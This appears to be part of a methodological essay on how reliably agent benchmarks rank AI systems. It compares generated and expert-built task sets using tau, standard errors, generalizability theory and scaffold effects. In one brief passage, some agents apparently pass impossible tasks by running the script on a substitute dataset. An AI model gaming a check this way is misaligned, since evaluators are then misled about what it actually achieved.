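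Expert accuracy ranks the systems in the same order as Masked accuracy, so its tau with Auto is also 0.6. Ranking by Expert landmarks puts ReAct-SUPER ahead of SWE-Agent among the GPT-4o systems, as Auto does, and tau rises to 0.8.

Random orderings of five systems can agree this well by chance. Of the 120 possible orderings, one reverses no pairs, four reverse one pair and nine reverse two. The chance of a tau of 0.6 or more is therefore 14 in 120, or about 12%, and the chance of 0.8 or more is 5 in 120, or about 4%. However, the comparison that gives 0.8 is the most favourable of several. Masked landmarks, for instance, give 0.6 again.

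Bootstrapping the five systems, with the tasks held fixed, gives a 95% interval for tau of 0 to 1. Each draw contains only 3.4 different systems on average. Some draws contain only two, which the two task sets rank in opposite orders, giving a tau of −1. Removing the weakest system, SWE-Agent with GPT-4o mini, gives a tau of 0.33 for the remaining four.

The sixth system on the Auto set, ReAct with GPT-4o mini, came third with 16.0%, ahead of ReAct with the stronger GPT-4o. SUPER gives no Masked or Expert score for it, so tau for all six systems could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.73, depending on where it would have ranked on the Masked set.

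### Two reversals of two tasks each

The Auto scores correspond to 47, 45, 37, 35 and 13 tasks out of 250. In both reversed pairs, the systems are 0.8 percentage points apart, which is two tasks.

The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 18% on 250 tasks, this gives 2.4 points, which is three times the gap. It is about 2.2 points for the two middle systems.

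Because both systems attempted the same tasks, the error in the difference between them may be smaller than these figures suggest. But a lead of two tasks is still weak evidence. The evidence would be strongest if the leading system solved every task the other did, plus two more. Even then, if each extra task had been equally likely to be solved by either system, there would be a 50% chance that the same system solved both.

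Rerunning the agents would add more variation. The team averaged three runs for the GPT-4o systems on the Expert set but not on the Auto set. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations, especially of agents, often vary more than this standard error predicts.

The order of these pairs is also uncertain on the Masked set. The gaps there are larger, at 4.5 and 5.5 points, but with 152 sub-problems each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Because some sub-problems share a notebook, the true standard error is probably larger. The reversals therefore don't show that either set ranks these systems wrongly.

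Four of the other eight pairs include SWE-Agent with GPT-4o mini, which trails every other system on Auto by at least 8.8 points, more than three standard errors of the difference. In the remaining four, each of the top two systems leads each of the middle two by 3.2 to 4.8 points, only 1 to 1.5 standard errors. The Auto tasks can thus separate a weak system from strong ones, as the curated tasks do, but 250 of them are too few to rank systems with similar scores.

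The problem is worse on the 50 Auto tasks that *AstaBench* (Bragg et al.) provides for development. At a success rate of 18%, the standard error on 50 tasks is 5.4 points, so a developer comparing two versions of an agent could easily mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

### How high tau could have been

Disagreement between close systems would reduce tau even if Auto and Masked measured the same ability. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives how much two independent benchmarks of equal size should agree. For large benchmarks, it finds that disagreement depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

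The expected tau is easy to calculate for a few systems. Let $p$ be the probability that a random sample of tasks puts the better of two systems first. Two independent samples give the same order with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ and opposite orders with probability $2p(1-p)$. The pair's expected contribution to tau is the difference, $(2p-1)^2$, and the expected tau is the average of these contributions over all pairs.

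Suppose the observed Auto scores are the systems' true success rates, and whether one system solves a task is independent of whether another does. Then $p$ is about 0.59 for the top two systems, which contributes 0.03. For ReAct-SUPER and ReAct with GPT-4o, which are 4.8 points apart, $p$ is 0.93 and the contribution is 0.73. The four pairs that include the weakest system contribute almost 1 each. The average over all ten pairs is 0.64, so we should expect a second sample of 250 Auto tasks to agree with the first no better than that.

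The same calculation for Masked gives 0.70. Using these two values as reliabilities, the ceiling on agreement between Auto and Masked is $\sqrt{0.64\times0.70}=0.67$.

The observed 0.6 is therefore close to the highest value that these systems and sample sizes could have given. This ceiling is a rough estimate. It is higher if the systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, and lower if the true gaps between systems are smaller than the observed ones. A proper split-half calculation requires the result of every system on every task. The team published the records of its ReAct-SUPER and SWE-Agent runs, so other researchers could do much of this calculation without rerunning the agents.

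Even the two curated sets, which share repositories and gold answers, don't give exactly the same ranking. Nine systems have accuracy scores on both Expert and Masked, and the tau-b between the two rankings, which corrects for ties, is 0.74. The top three systems keep their order, but some of the weaker ones change places.

But being near the ceiling doesn't prove that Auto measures the same ability as the curated sets. The five systems use only two models, GPT-4o and its cheaper version, GPT-4o mini. On the Masked set, every GPT-4o system beats every GPT-4o mini system. Ranking the systems by model alone would therefore order all six cross-model pairs correctly, while the Auto set reverses one of them. Knowing the model doesn't help to order the other four pairs, in which both systems use the same model, and the Auto set agrees with Masked on three of those. Three out of four is very little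 evidence that the Auto tasks measure anything beyond the model's general capability.

### Separating the tasks from the scoring

Even a larger sample would not show whether a disagreement between the Auto and Masked rankings came from the tasks or the scoring, because the two sets differ in both. These differences could also cancel out, so that the rankings agree even though both differences matter.

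A crossed design, which scores each kind of task in both ways, can separate the effects:

| | Gold answers | Script-Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-curated tasks | Scores published | Possible from records of existing runs |
| Generated tasks | Requires expert solutions | Scores published |

Comparing the columns within a row shows the effect of the scoring, because both scores come from the same runs and luck in the agents' attempts or in the choice of tasks affects them alike. Comparing the rows within a column shows the effect of the tasks. If changing the scoring reorders the systems on generated tasks but not on expert ones, the check works worse for generated tasks.

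*RankShift* used such a design, varying the format of the correct answers and the rule for matching a model's output to them one at a time. When only the matching rule changed, the rankings had a tau of 0.55 to 0.82. When only the format changed, tau was 0.40 under one rule and 0.30 under another. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the format, which a single comparison that changed both at once could not have shown.

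The top right cell would take the least work to fill. Researchers would apply Script-Executed to every system's recorded runs on the Expert and Masked sets, not just those of the one agent that *SUPER* used to validate the rule.

Expert landmarks already partly substitute for that cell. Scoring by landmarks instead of accuracy removes one of the two disagreements with Auto, over the order of the top two systems. That reversal may come from the scoring, though SWE-Agent still leads on the Masked set when scored by landmarks. The other disagreement remains, because ReAct with GPT-4o beats ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o mini on both curated sets by either measure. It is more likely due to the tasks or to chance.

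The bottom left cell is expensive to fill because experts would have to solve generated tasks. At the Expert set's cost of $146 per task, 50 solutions would cost about $7,300. The total would be somewhat higher because 81% of the Auto tasks are feasible, so the experts would have to attempt about 62 to get 50 solutions. They would also have to write the missing settings into the task texts. The researchers would then need to rerun all the systems on the changed tasks and score those runs both ways.

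A better test is possible now than in 2024, because the systems that Bragg and colleagues ran on the Expert set scored from under 4% to 41%. Running at least ten of these systems on several hundred Auto tasks, and applying Script-Executed to their Expert runs, would give results for every combination of task set and metric except the expensive one, which is scoring Auto tasks against expert solutions.

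## How many tasks, models and scaffolds a ranking needs

Going from 45 tasks to 600 makes every score more precise. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this effect by running coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. With 45 tasks, they could detect a difference of a dozen percentage points between two systems only about half the time, while with 445 tasks they could detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

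A developer choosing between two finished systems therefore gains a lot from a larger task set. But many readers use rankings to choose between models, each of which can run in many scaffolds. A ranking of models can contain errors that adding tasks doesn't fix.

### Where the variation comes from

Psychologists developed generalizability theory for tests whose results depend on more than the person taking them, for example on which questions the test contains and who marks the answers. Hardy and colleagues apply it to agents, with models as the test-takers. They split the variation in results into several parts, four of which affect the order of models:

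- **Model variance**, $\sigma_M^2$: some models are better than others on average, over all tasks and scaffolds.
- **Model-by-task variance**, $\sigma_{MT}^2$: some models do relatively well on particular tasks.
- **Model-by-scaffold variance**, $\sigma_{MS}^2$: some models do relatively well in particular scaffolds, as GPT-5 did in ReAct on SUPER's Expert tasks.
- **Residual variance**, $\sigma_e^2$: luck in single attempts, plus anything peculiar to one model in one scaffold on one task.

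Only model variance is signal for someone ranking models. If every model attempts the same $n_t$ tasks in the same $n_s$ scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

$$R_M=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t\,n_s}}$$

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and their true averages. The formula omits overall differences in task difficulty and scaffold quality because they raise or lower all models' scores together.

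As the number of tasks grows, the two terms divided by $n_t$ shrink to nothing, but the model-by-scaffold term stays:

$$\lim_{n_t\to\infty}R_M=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MS}^2/n_s}$$

Only more scaffolds can raise this ceiling.

### An invented example

Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-by-task variance is 1, the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is 3.29. Only the residual variance comes from theory. Hardy and colleagues measure success in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on that scale chance adds a variance of $\pi^2/3\approx3.29$ to a single pass-or-fail result.

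With 45 tasks and one scaffold, the denominator is $1+1/45+0.5+3.29/45=1.595$, so the reliability is 0.63. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 45 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
| 45 | 3 | 135 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.85 | 87% |

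The last column assumes that all the effects follow a bell curve. Adding 555 tasks puts about one more pair in every hundred in the right order. Keeping the original 45 tasks and adding two scaffolds corrects about seven pairs in every hundred, with less than a quarter as many runs.

Ranking complete systems gives a different result, because differences between scaffolds then count as signal too. Suppose the scaffolds themselves have a variance of 0.5 and the task-by-scaffold variance is 1. The signal is then $1+0.5+0.5=2$, and the error is $(1+1+3.29)/n_t$, all of which shrinks as tasks are added. Reliability is 0.94 with 45 tasks and above 0.99 with 600.

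The formula depends on how much the models differ, not on how many there are. With 45 tasks and one scaffold, reliability falls from 0.63 to 0.30 if the ranking covers only closely matched models, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. Raising it above 0.8 would then take about ten scaffolds, even with 600 tasks.

### What Hardy and colleagues found

The study uses 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton University, and supply nearly all the data: 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks from many benchmarks, which the researchers used to check one of the main results.

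These are the reliabilities for the nine HAL benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
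| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All nine task sets rank systems reliably, but their reliability for ranking models varies from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise that reliability by at most 0.10. The three largest sets are among the four least reliable for ranking models.

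CORE-Bench Hard is the most reliable for ranking models, even with only 45 tasks. It is also the closest in kind to SUPER's Expert set, because its tasks involve reproducing results from published papers using the papers' code. But its reliability depends on the models in the sample, whose scores varied more on it than on any other HAL benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) already treats CORE-Bench as saturated. When nearly every model solves nearly every task, adding more tasks of the same kind can't distinguish the models.

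The estimates for models are also rough, since each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models at 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58) and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The exact values could easily be wrong, but the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real.

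### How much scaffolds reorder models

Studies that run the same models in several scaffolds show the model-by-scaffold variance more directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. On 63 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in the OpenHands scaffold but lost by 30 points in the PI scaffold. On a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks, the five models' rankings in OpenHands and PI have a Kendall's tau of −0.2, which means that six of the ten pairs of models are in the opposite order.

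Two scaffold behaviours seen in the logs may explain this. Commands in PI have no time limit by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, though GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which mostly hurt Kimi K3 because it often repeated an incomplete editing command. Such behaviours would favour the same models wherever commands hang or agents repeat failing actions, whether an expert or a language model wrote the task.

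Liu and Han found smaller effects. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated some runs unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as running the same system again. On the larger task set, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. But OpenCode, one of the three scaffolds, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model.

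*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fits SWE-bench leaderboard scores with one fixed effect for each model and one for each scaffold. The fit explains 98.9% of the variation, but it uses 16 free parameters for 20 model-scaffold combinations, so it would fit well almost regardless of the data. The high figure is therefore weak evidence that scores hardly depend on how well a model suits a particular scaffold.

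The model-by-scaffold variance therefore has to be measured for each kind of task. This takes at least two scaffolds, with most of the models run in both.

### One pipeline counts as one benchmark

A model can also do relatively well on a particular benchmark. If a ranking is supposed to hold beyond that benchmark, this adds two more sources of error, a model-by-benchmark variance $\sigma_{MB}^2$ and a variance $\sigma_{MBS}^2$ for combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. With $n_b$ benchmarks and unlimited tasks in each, the ceiling becomes

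$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_b}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MBS}^2}{n_b\,n_s}}$$

Hardy and colleagues' estimates for these four variances, pooled over the nine HAL benchmarks, are about 0.61, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.30, in the order $M$, $MB$, $MS$, $MBS$. Putting them into the formula, with the small task-level terms added back, gives these approximate reliabilities for one scaffold:

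| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, 45 tasks | 0.43 |
| One benchmark, 600 tasks | 0.46 |
| Two benchmarks, 300 tasks each | 0.59 |
| Nine benchmarks, about 67 tasks each | 0.75 |

The study itself projects a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.75, when the same number of tasks comes from nine benchmarks instead of one. The Harbor Index data show the same pattern.

In this analysis, a benchmark is a set of tasks built and graded the same way. SUPER's 604 Auto tasks are one benchmark because the same filter and prompt produced them all and the same execution check scores them. A model that is unusually good at installing packages has an advantage throughout the set, and adding 6,000 tasks from the same pipeline would only measure that advantage more precisely. Adding a second pipeline, with different sources and a different check, would help average it out.

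But the gain from a second pipeline may be smaller than the table suggests. HAL's benchmarks range from web browsing to competitive programming, so a model's results can vary more across them than across two pipelines that both generate research-code tasks. Measuring the variance between such pipelines requires building at least two and running the same models on both.

Spreading tasks over several benchmarks also saves money. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 random tasks from each HAL benchmark, 135 in total, and repeated this 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, and cost an estimated 82% less to produce. The top model stayed the same in 83% of the draws. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation was 0.98 and the top model stayed the same in 99% of the draws.

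### Choosing tasks by difficulty

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. A task can separate two agents only if one passes and the other fails. This happens for 50% of pairs when each agent has a 50% chance of passing, for 42% when the chance is 30% or 70%, and for 18% when it is 10% or 90%.

Ndzomga tested this filter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with results from 101 agents, and on seven HAL benchmarks. In each test, Ndzomga selected tasks using some agents' results and then ranked other agents on them. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and rankings on the remaining tasks had Spearman correlations of about 0.90 to 0.99 with those on the full benchmarks. On SciCode, which is very hard, only four of 65 tasks were in the range, and the correlation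 was 0.74.

Changing the scaffold made predicted scores much less accurate, but predicted rankings only slightly less accurate. With one agent held out at a time, the best selection method for each benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.95, and its predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores on the full benchmark. With every agent that used a particular scaffold held out, the rank correlation was 0.92, but the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. Kendall's tau was 0.80 in this second test, so one pair of agents in ten was in the wrong order.

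These correlations are partly due to overlap, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, the filter keeps 39 of the 89 tasks used for the full ranking. A generated set shares no tasks with its expert-curated counterpart, so overlap can't raise its correlation.

A random selection of the same size often did nearly as well on average. Both methods reached 0.98 on Terminal-Bench. On CORE-Bench Hard, where only about 15 tasks remained, the filter averaged 0.90 and random selection averaged 0.78, and the worst random draw scored 0.59. Other work suggests that careful selection matters most for very small sets. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), a designed subset of 10 exam questions beat a random one but could consistently order two models only if they were about 12 points apart. With 500 questions, both kinds of subset could order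 models 2 points apart. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a tau of 0.88 between rankings from random sets of 40 tasks and the full ranking of 25 entries, and concludes that choosing the tasks adds little to the ranking.

Selecting tasks by difficulty is less suitable when the scores themselves matter. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) finds that spreading tasks across all difficulty levels gives the best estimates of one commercial agent's scores. The full score depends on the proportions of tasks at each difficulty level, which a set without easy or hard tasks does not preserve.

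For generated sets, the filter also removes impossible tasks that every agent fails. But if some agents pass an impossible task by running the script on a substitute dataset, its pass rate could be 40%, and the filter would keep it. The filter also needs results from five to ten agents on the full set before it can start, and closer to fifteen for stable results. As agents improve, tasks' pass rates move out of the filter's range, and a sudden jump in ability can make the selection useless.

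### Ranking systems and ranking models

Both studies find that a few dozen tasks can often replace a whole benchmark, and that rankings are more reliable than scores. Hardy and colleagues found scores less reliable than rankings on all nine HAL benchmarks, and close to useless on several. Seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks are among those nine, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

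Ndzomga's finding that order survives a change of scaffold is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' finding that a new scaffold can put models in a different order, because Ndzomga ranks systems. Ndzomga chose tasks without any results from one scaffold, such as OpenHands, and then ranked the systems that use that scaffold on those tasks and on the full benchmark. The test shows that a selection of tasks still works for systems whose scaffold played no part in choosing it, which fits the reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 that Hardy and colleagues report for systems. Because each system kept its own scaffold in both rankings, the test does not show whether models keep their order when they move from one scaffold to another.

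Ndzomga suggests that scaffolds rarely lift a weaker model above a much stronger one, and that there may be too few scaffolds tuned to one family of models to affect the overall ranking. The study's data can't confirm either explanation. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with the first explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last of the five models on the command-line tasks in all four scaffolds, while Claude Opus 5 ranked first in one and third in two others.

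## What comparisons of agent benchmarks have found

Since *SUPER*, several teams have each tested a set of systems on both automatically built tasks and a human-built benchmark, in fields from physics to software repair. Most did not calculate how well the two rankings agreed, but they published enough scores for others to do so.

One of these teams, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), built both sets of tasks itself. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* tests agents on laboratory work in condensed-matter physics. Its benchmark, Q-DevBench, replaces real instruments with software that returns recorded measurements. An agent has to decide what to measure, run the measurement and interpret the result, for example to find the temperature of a superconducting transition. Physicists contributed 37 tasks. A pipeline of language models wrote 47 more from published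 papers and their data, and an expert reviewed these.

The other teams compared a new, automatically built set with an existing benchmark. In AutoSciBench, agents invent data-analysis tasks and revise them until a solver fails. TerminalWorld rebuilds tasks from recordings of terminal sessions, and SetUpAgent turns code changes on GitHub into bug-fixing tasks. The Spearman correlations in this table come from the published scores:

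| Generated set | Reference set | Systems | Average on reference set | Average on generated set | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-DevBench, generated tasks | Q-DevBench, expert tasks | 9 | 1.88 of 4 | 3.07 of 4 | Order reported for four models only |
| Computational biology, by Claude Opus 4.8 | CompBioBench | 10 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 0.76 |
| Computational biology, by GPT-5.6 Sol | CompBioBench | 10 | 79.8% | 74.1% | 0.76 |
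| Materials science, by Claude Opus 4.8 | MatTools | 10 | 95.7% | 70.2% | 0.59 |
| Materials science, by GPT-5.6 Sol | MatTools | 10 | 95.7% | 77.6% | 0.38 |
| TerminalWorld, 200 reviewed tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8 | 67.6% | 54.8% | 0.26 |
| SWEE-Bench | SWE-bench | 5 | 9.2% | 8.7% | 1.0 |
| SWA-Bench | SWE-bench | 5 | 9.2% | 6.8% | 0.9 |

### Scores move in both directions

On a four-point scale, agents scored 1.19 points higher on Q-DevBench's generated tasks than on its expert tasks. The same language-model judge graded both against written rubrics, whereas *SUPER* scored its two kinds of task by different methods. The difference in Q-DevBench must therefore come from the tasks, their rubrics or the models' prior knowledge.

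Cai and colleagues think the generated tasks involve narrower analysis and fewer multi-step judgments than the expert tasks. This fits the pipeline's design. To keep each task answerable from the data, the pipeline ties it to one part of one dataset, which leaves little need to combine measurements. Agents also lost most of their marks on the expert tasks in analysis. They met 70% to 83% of the grading criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them.

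The rubrics for the generated tasks may also have been more lenient, because experts supervised every stage of the expert tasks but saw the generated ones only at the end. Models are also more likely to have seen the answers to the generated tasks during training, because every generated task starts from a published paper, whereas 17 of the 37 expert tasks use unreleased data.

AutoSciBench's revisions lowered scores instead. In computational biology, the average score fell by 22 points on the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 generated and by 6 points on those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 still solved about half of its own tasks. Some tasks never became hard within the ten rounds of revision, and a model that fails three times in a row can succeed on a later attempt.

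Scores can also shift by different amounts for different models within one comparison. Vergopoulos and colleagues ran three models in AutoCodeRover, a scaffold for fixing bugs. GPT-4o solved 16.6% of the SWE-bench tasks they used and 10.2% of SWA-Bench, while GPT-4o mini solved 8.2% of the SWE-bench tasks and 8.4% of SWA-Bench. GPT-4o ranked higher on both, but its lead was 8.4 percentage points on SWE-bench and 1.8 on SWA-Bench.

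### Where the order held

The two benchmarks built with SetUpAgent, SWEE-Bench and SWA-Bench, agree best with their reference, SWE-bench. The comparison covers five systems. Three are scaffolds running GPT-4o mini, and the other two are one of those scaffolds, AutoCodeRover, running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. SWEE-Bench ranks the five in the same order as SWE-bench. SWA-Bench reverses the top two, with Claude 3.5 Haiku ahead of GPT-4o by 0.6 points, or about three of 535 tasks.

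This was an easy test because the systems' SWE-bench scores range from 2.8% to 16.6%, with most gaps large for sets of this size, and the two new sets use the same kinds of issue and test as SWE-bench. The comparison shows that automating the installation and using other repositories changed the systems' ranking little. It does not show what happens when a language model writes the tasks.

Q-DevBench does test that, but Cai and colleagues report only that the four models running in Claude Code ranked in the same order on the generated tasks as on the expert ones. On the expert tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.22, Opus 4.5 scored 1.94, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.65 and Haiku 4.5 scored 1.52. This result covers only six of the 36 possible pairs among the nine systems. A random ordering of four models would match once in 24 times, so the agreement is probably not luck. But the order was predictable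 from Anthropic's product range, since the newer Opus ranked above the older one and the larger models ranked above the smaller ones.

The other five systems, all OpenAI models in Codex CLI, would be a harder test because they scored close together on the expert tasks, between 1.75 and 2.19, and two pairs of them differ only in how much reasoning the model was allowed. Even the expert tasks can barely rank these systems. After ten systems had attempted each task five times, a statistical test could separate only 17 of the 45 pairs, mostly the strongest from the weakest. If the generated tasks ordered the middle-ranked systems differently, another set of 37 expert tasks might well do the same.

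AutoSciBench has the most informative data, because ten models of widely varying strength attempted one human-made set and two generated ones. These are the scores in computational biology, in percent, with each model's rank in brackets. An asterisk marks a score from the CompBioBench leaderboard at a reasoning effort that was unreported or different from the one Kim and colleagues used:

| Model | CompBioBench | Set by Opus 4.8 | Set by GPT-5.6 Sol |
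|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0* (1) | 81.0 (1) | 96.0 (1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.0 (2) | 72.7 (2) | 88.7 (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.7 (3) | 66.9 (3) | 81.2 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4* (4) | 50.7 (8) | 80.3 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 (5) | 61.5 (4) | 86.0 (3) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 (6) | 54.4 (7) | 77.7 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.5* (7) | 46.0 (9) | 60.7 (9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.0* (8) | 59.3 (5) | 81.3 (4) |
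| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.0* (9) | 54.7 (6) | 78.5 (7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.0* (10) | 26.7 (10) | 10.7 (10) |

All three sets have the same top two models and the same last one. Each generated set ranks eight of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from the human-made set, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.64 and a Spearman correlation of 0.76. The Spearman correlation is slightly below 0.79, Epoch AI's typical figure for two benchmarks in the same category. The two generated sets agree with each other much more closely, at 0.93.

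The asterisks make the disagreement hard to interpret, because only four models have scores at the same effort on all three sets: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. These four rank in the same order on Opus 4.8's set as on CompBioBench. On GPT-5.6 Sol's set, the only change is that GPT-5.6 Sol falls behind GPT-5.5.

### A penalty for the model used as solver

GPT-5.6 Sol had a disadvantage on that set because it was both the generator and the solver, and the pipeline favoured tasks that the solver failed. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same disadvantage on its own set. In computational biology, each of the two models ranks two places lower on the set refined against it than on the other model's set.

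The effect is larger in materials science. Opus 4.8 ranks ninth on its own set and fourth on GPT-5.6 Sol's, while GPT-5.6 Sol ties for seventh on its own set and comes third on Opus 4.8's. In clinical imaging, there is hardly any effect. GPT-5.6 Sol is one place lower on its own set, and Opus 4.8 is about one place higher. The lead of GPT-5.6 Sol over Opus 4.8, in percentage points, shows how much the choice of solver can matter:

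| Field | On Opus 4.8's set | On GPT-5.6 Sol's set |
|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| Materials science | 23.3 | −13.3 |
| Clinical imaging | 6.1 | 2.0 |

In materials science, each model scores well above the other on the tasks the other generated, so neither set of tasks shows which model is better in the field.

The penalty doesn't seem to extend to other models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks eighth on CompBioBench but fifth on Opus 4.8's set, and GPT-5.5 ranks fifth on CompBioBench but third on GPT-5.6 Sol's set. Without the two solvers, the remaining eight models are in the same order on both generated computational-biology sets. Some of that agreement is luck, since GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna are less than a point apart on each set. But it suggests that most of the disagreement between the two sets came from each one penalising a different solver.

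Leaving out the solvers also raises the correlation with CompBioBench, from 0.76 to 0.81 for both sets. Four pairs of agents are still ranked in opposite orders, all involving Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, which do better on the generated tasks. Both models' CompBioBench results are marked with an asterisk. If those runs used less reasoning effort, the remaining disagreement may have little to do with who wrote the tasks.

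A model's penalty on tasks it generated is most misleading when a developer compares the model with its successor. Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points, averaged over the three fields, on the sets Opus 4.8 generated. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.1 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's sets. Kim and colleagues take these gaps as a sign of how quickly agents improve, but the gaps are only 6.6 and 3.3 points on the sets generated by the rival model. The Claude gap may be smaller there partly because GPT-5.6 Sol's sets are easier and leave less room for higher scores. That can't explain the smaller GPT gap, because Opus 4.8's sets are harder. Most of the apparent progress probably came from testing the older model on tasks chosen for its failures.

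The simplest remedy is to leave the solver out of the ranking. If developers have to include it, they can rank it on a set refined against another model. Combining sets refined against several models would spread the penalty across those models but not remove it.

The way a pipeline builds its tasks can also put some scaffolds at a disadvantage. About a tenth of TerminalWorld's tasks run on old versions of Linux whose software repositories have closed. Most scaffolds have to be installed inside the task's container, and on these systems the installation fails. Terminus-2, the testing software's own scaffold, needs no installation. With Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands failed to start on 43 of 200 tasks and Terminus-2 on 7. Chu and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and scaffold, and OpenHands came last with 45.0%. Counting only the tasks on which each combination could start, it scored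 57.3% and came fifth. Chu and colleagues report both figures, but the first on its own makes a fault in the environment look like a failure of the agent.

### How much a correlation of 0.20 shows

Outside materials science, the lowest agreement is between TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of expert-written command-line tasks. Chu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.20 between the two. They conclude that TerminalWorld tests different abilities, especially finding and using specialised tools, and that scores on expert-written tasks can overestimate how well agents handle real terminal work.

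The correlation comes from eight models:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | TerminalWorld | Scaffold on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 53.5% | Codex CLI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 62.5% | Terminus-2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 55.0% | Terminus-2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | 50.0% | Developer's own |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | 57.5% | Terminus-2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4% | 54.0% | Terminus-2 |
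| GLM 5.1 | 63.5% | 57.0% | Terminus-2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.0% | 49.0% | Claude Code |

With only eight data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Removing GPT-5.5, which is far ahead on Terminal-Bench but sixth on TerminalWorld, raises the correlation to 0.57.

GPT-5.5 also ran under very different conditions on the two sets. The Terminal-Bench scores are the developers' own, and OpenAI used its own scaffold with the model's reasoning set to extra high. On TerminalWorld, every model ran in Terminus-2 at its default reasoning setting, which for GPT-5.5 is medium. The reasoning setting might explain the fall, but the scaffold alone probably doesn't, because GPT-5.5 scored only 48.5% on TerminalWorld in Codex CLI. Among the five models that used Terminus-2 on both sets, the correlation is 0.49, but five models are too few to conclude much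 from.

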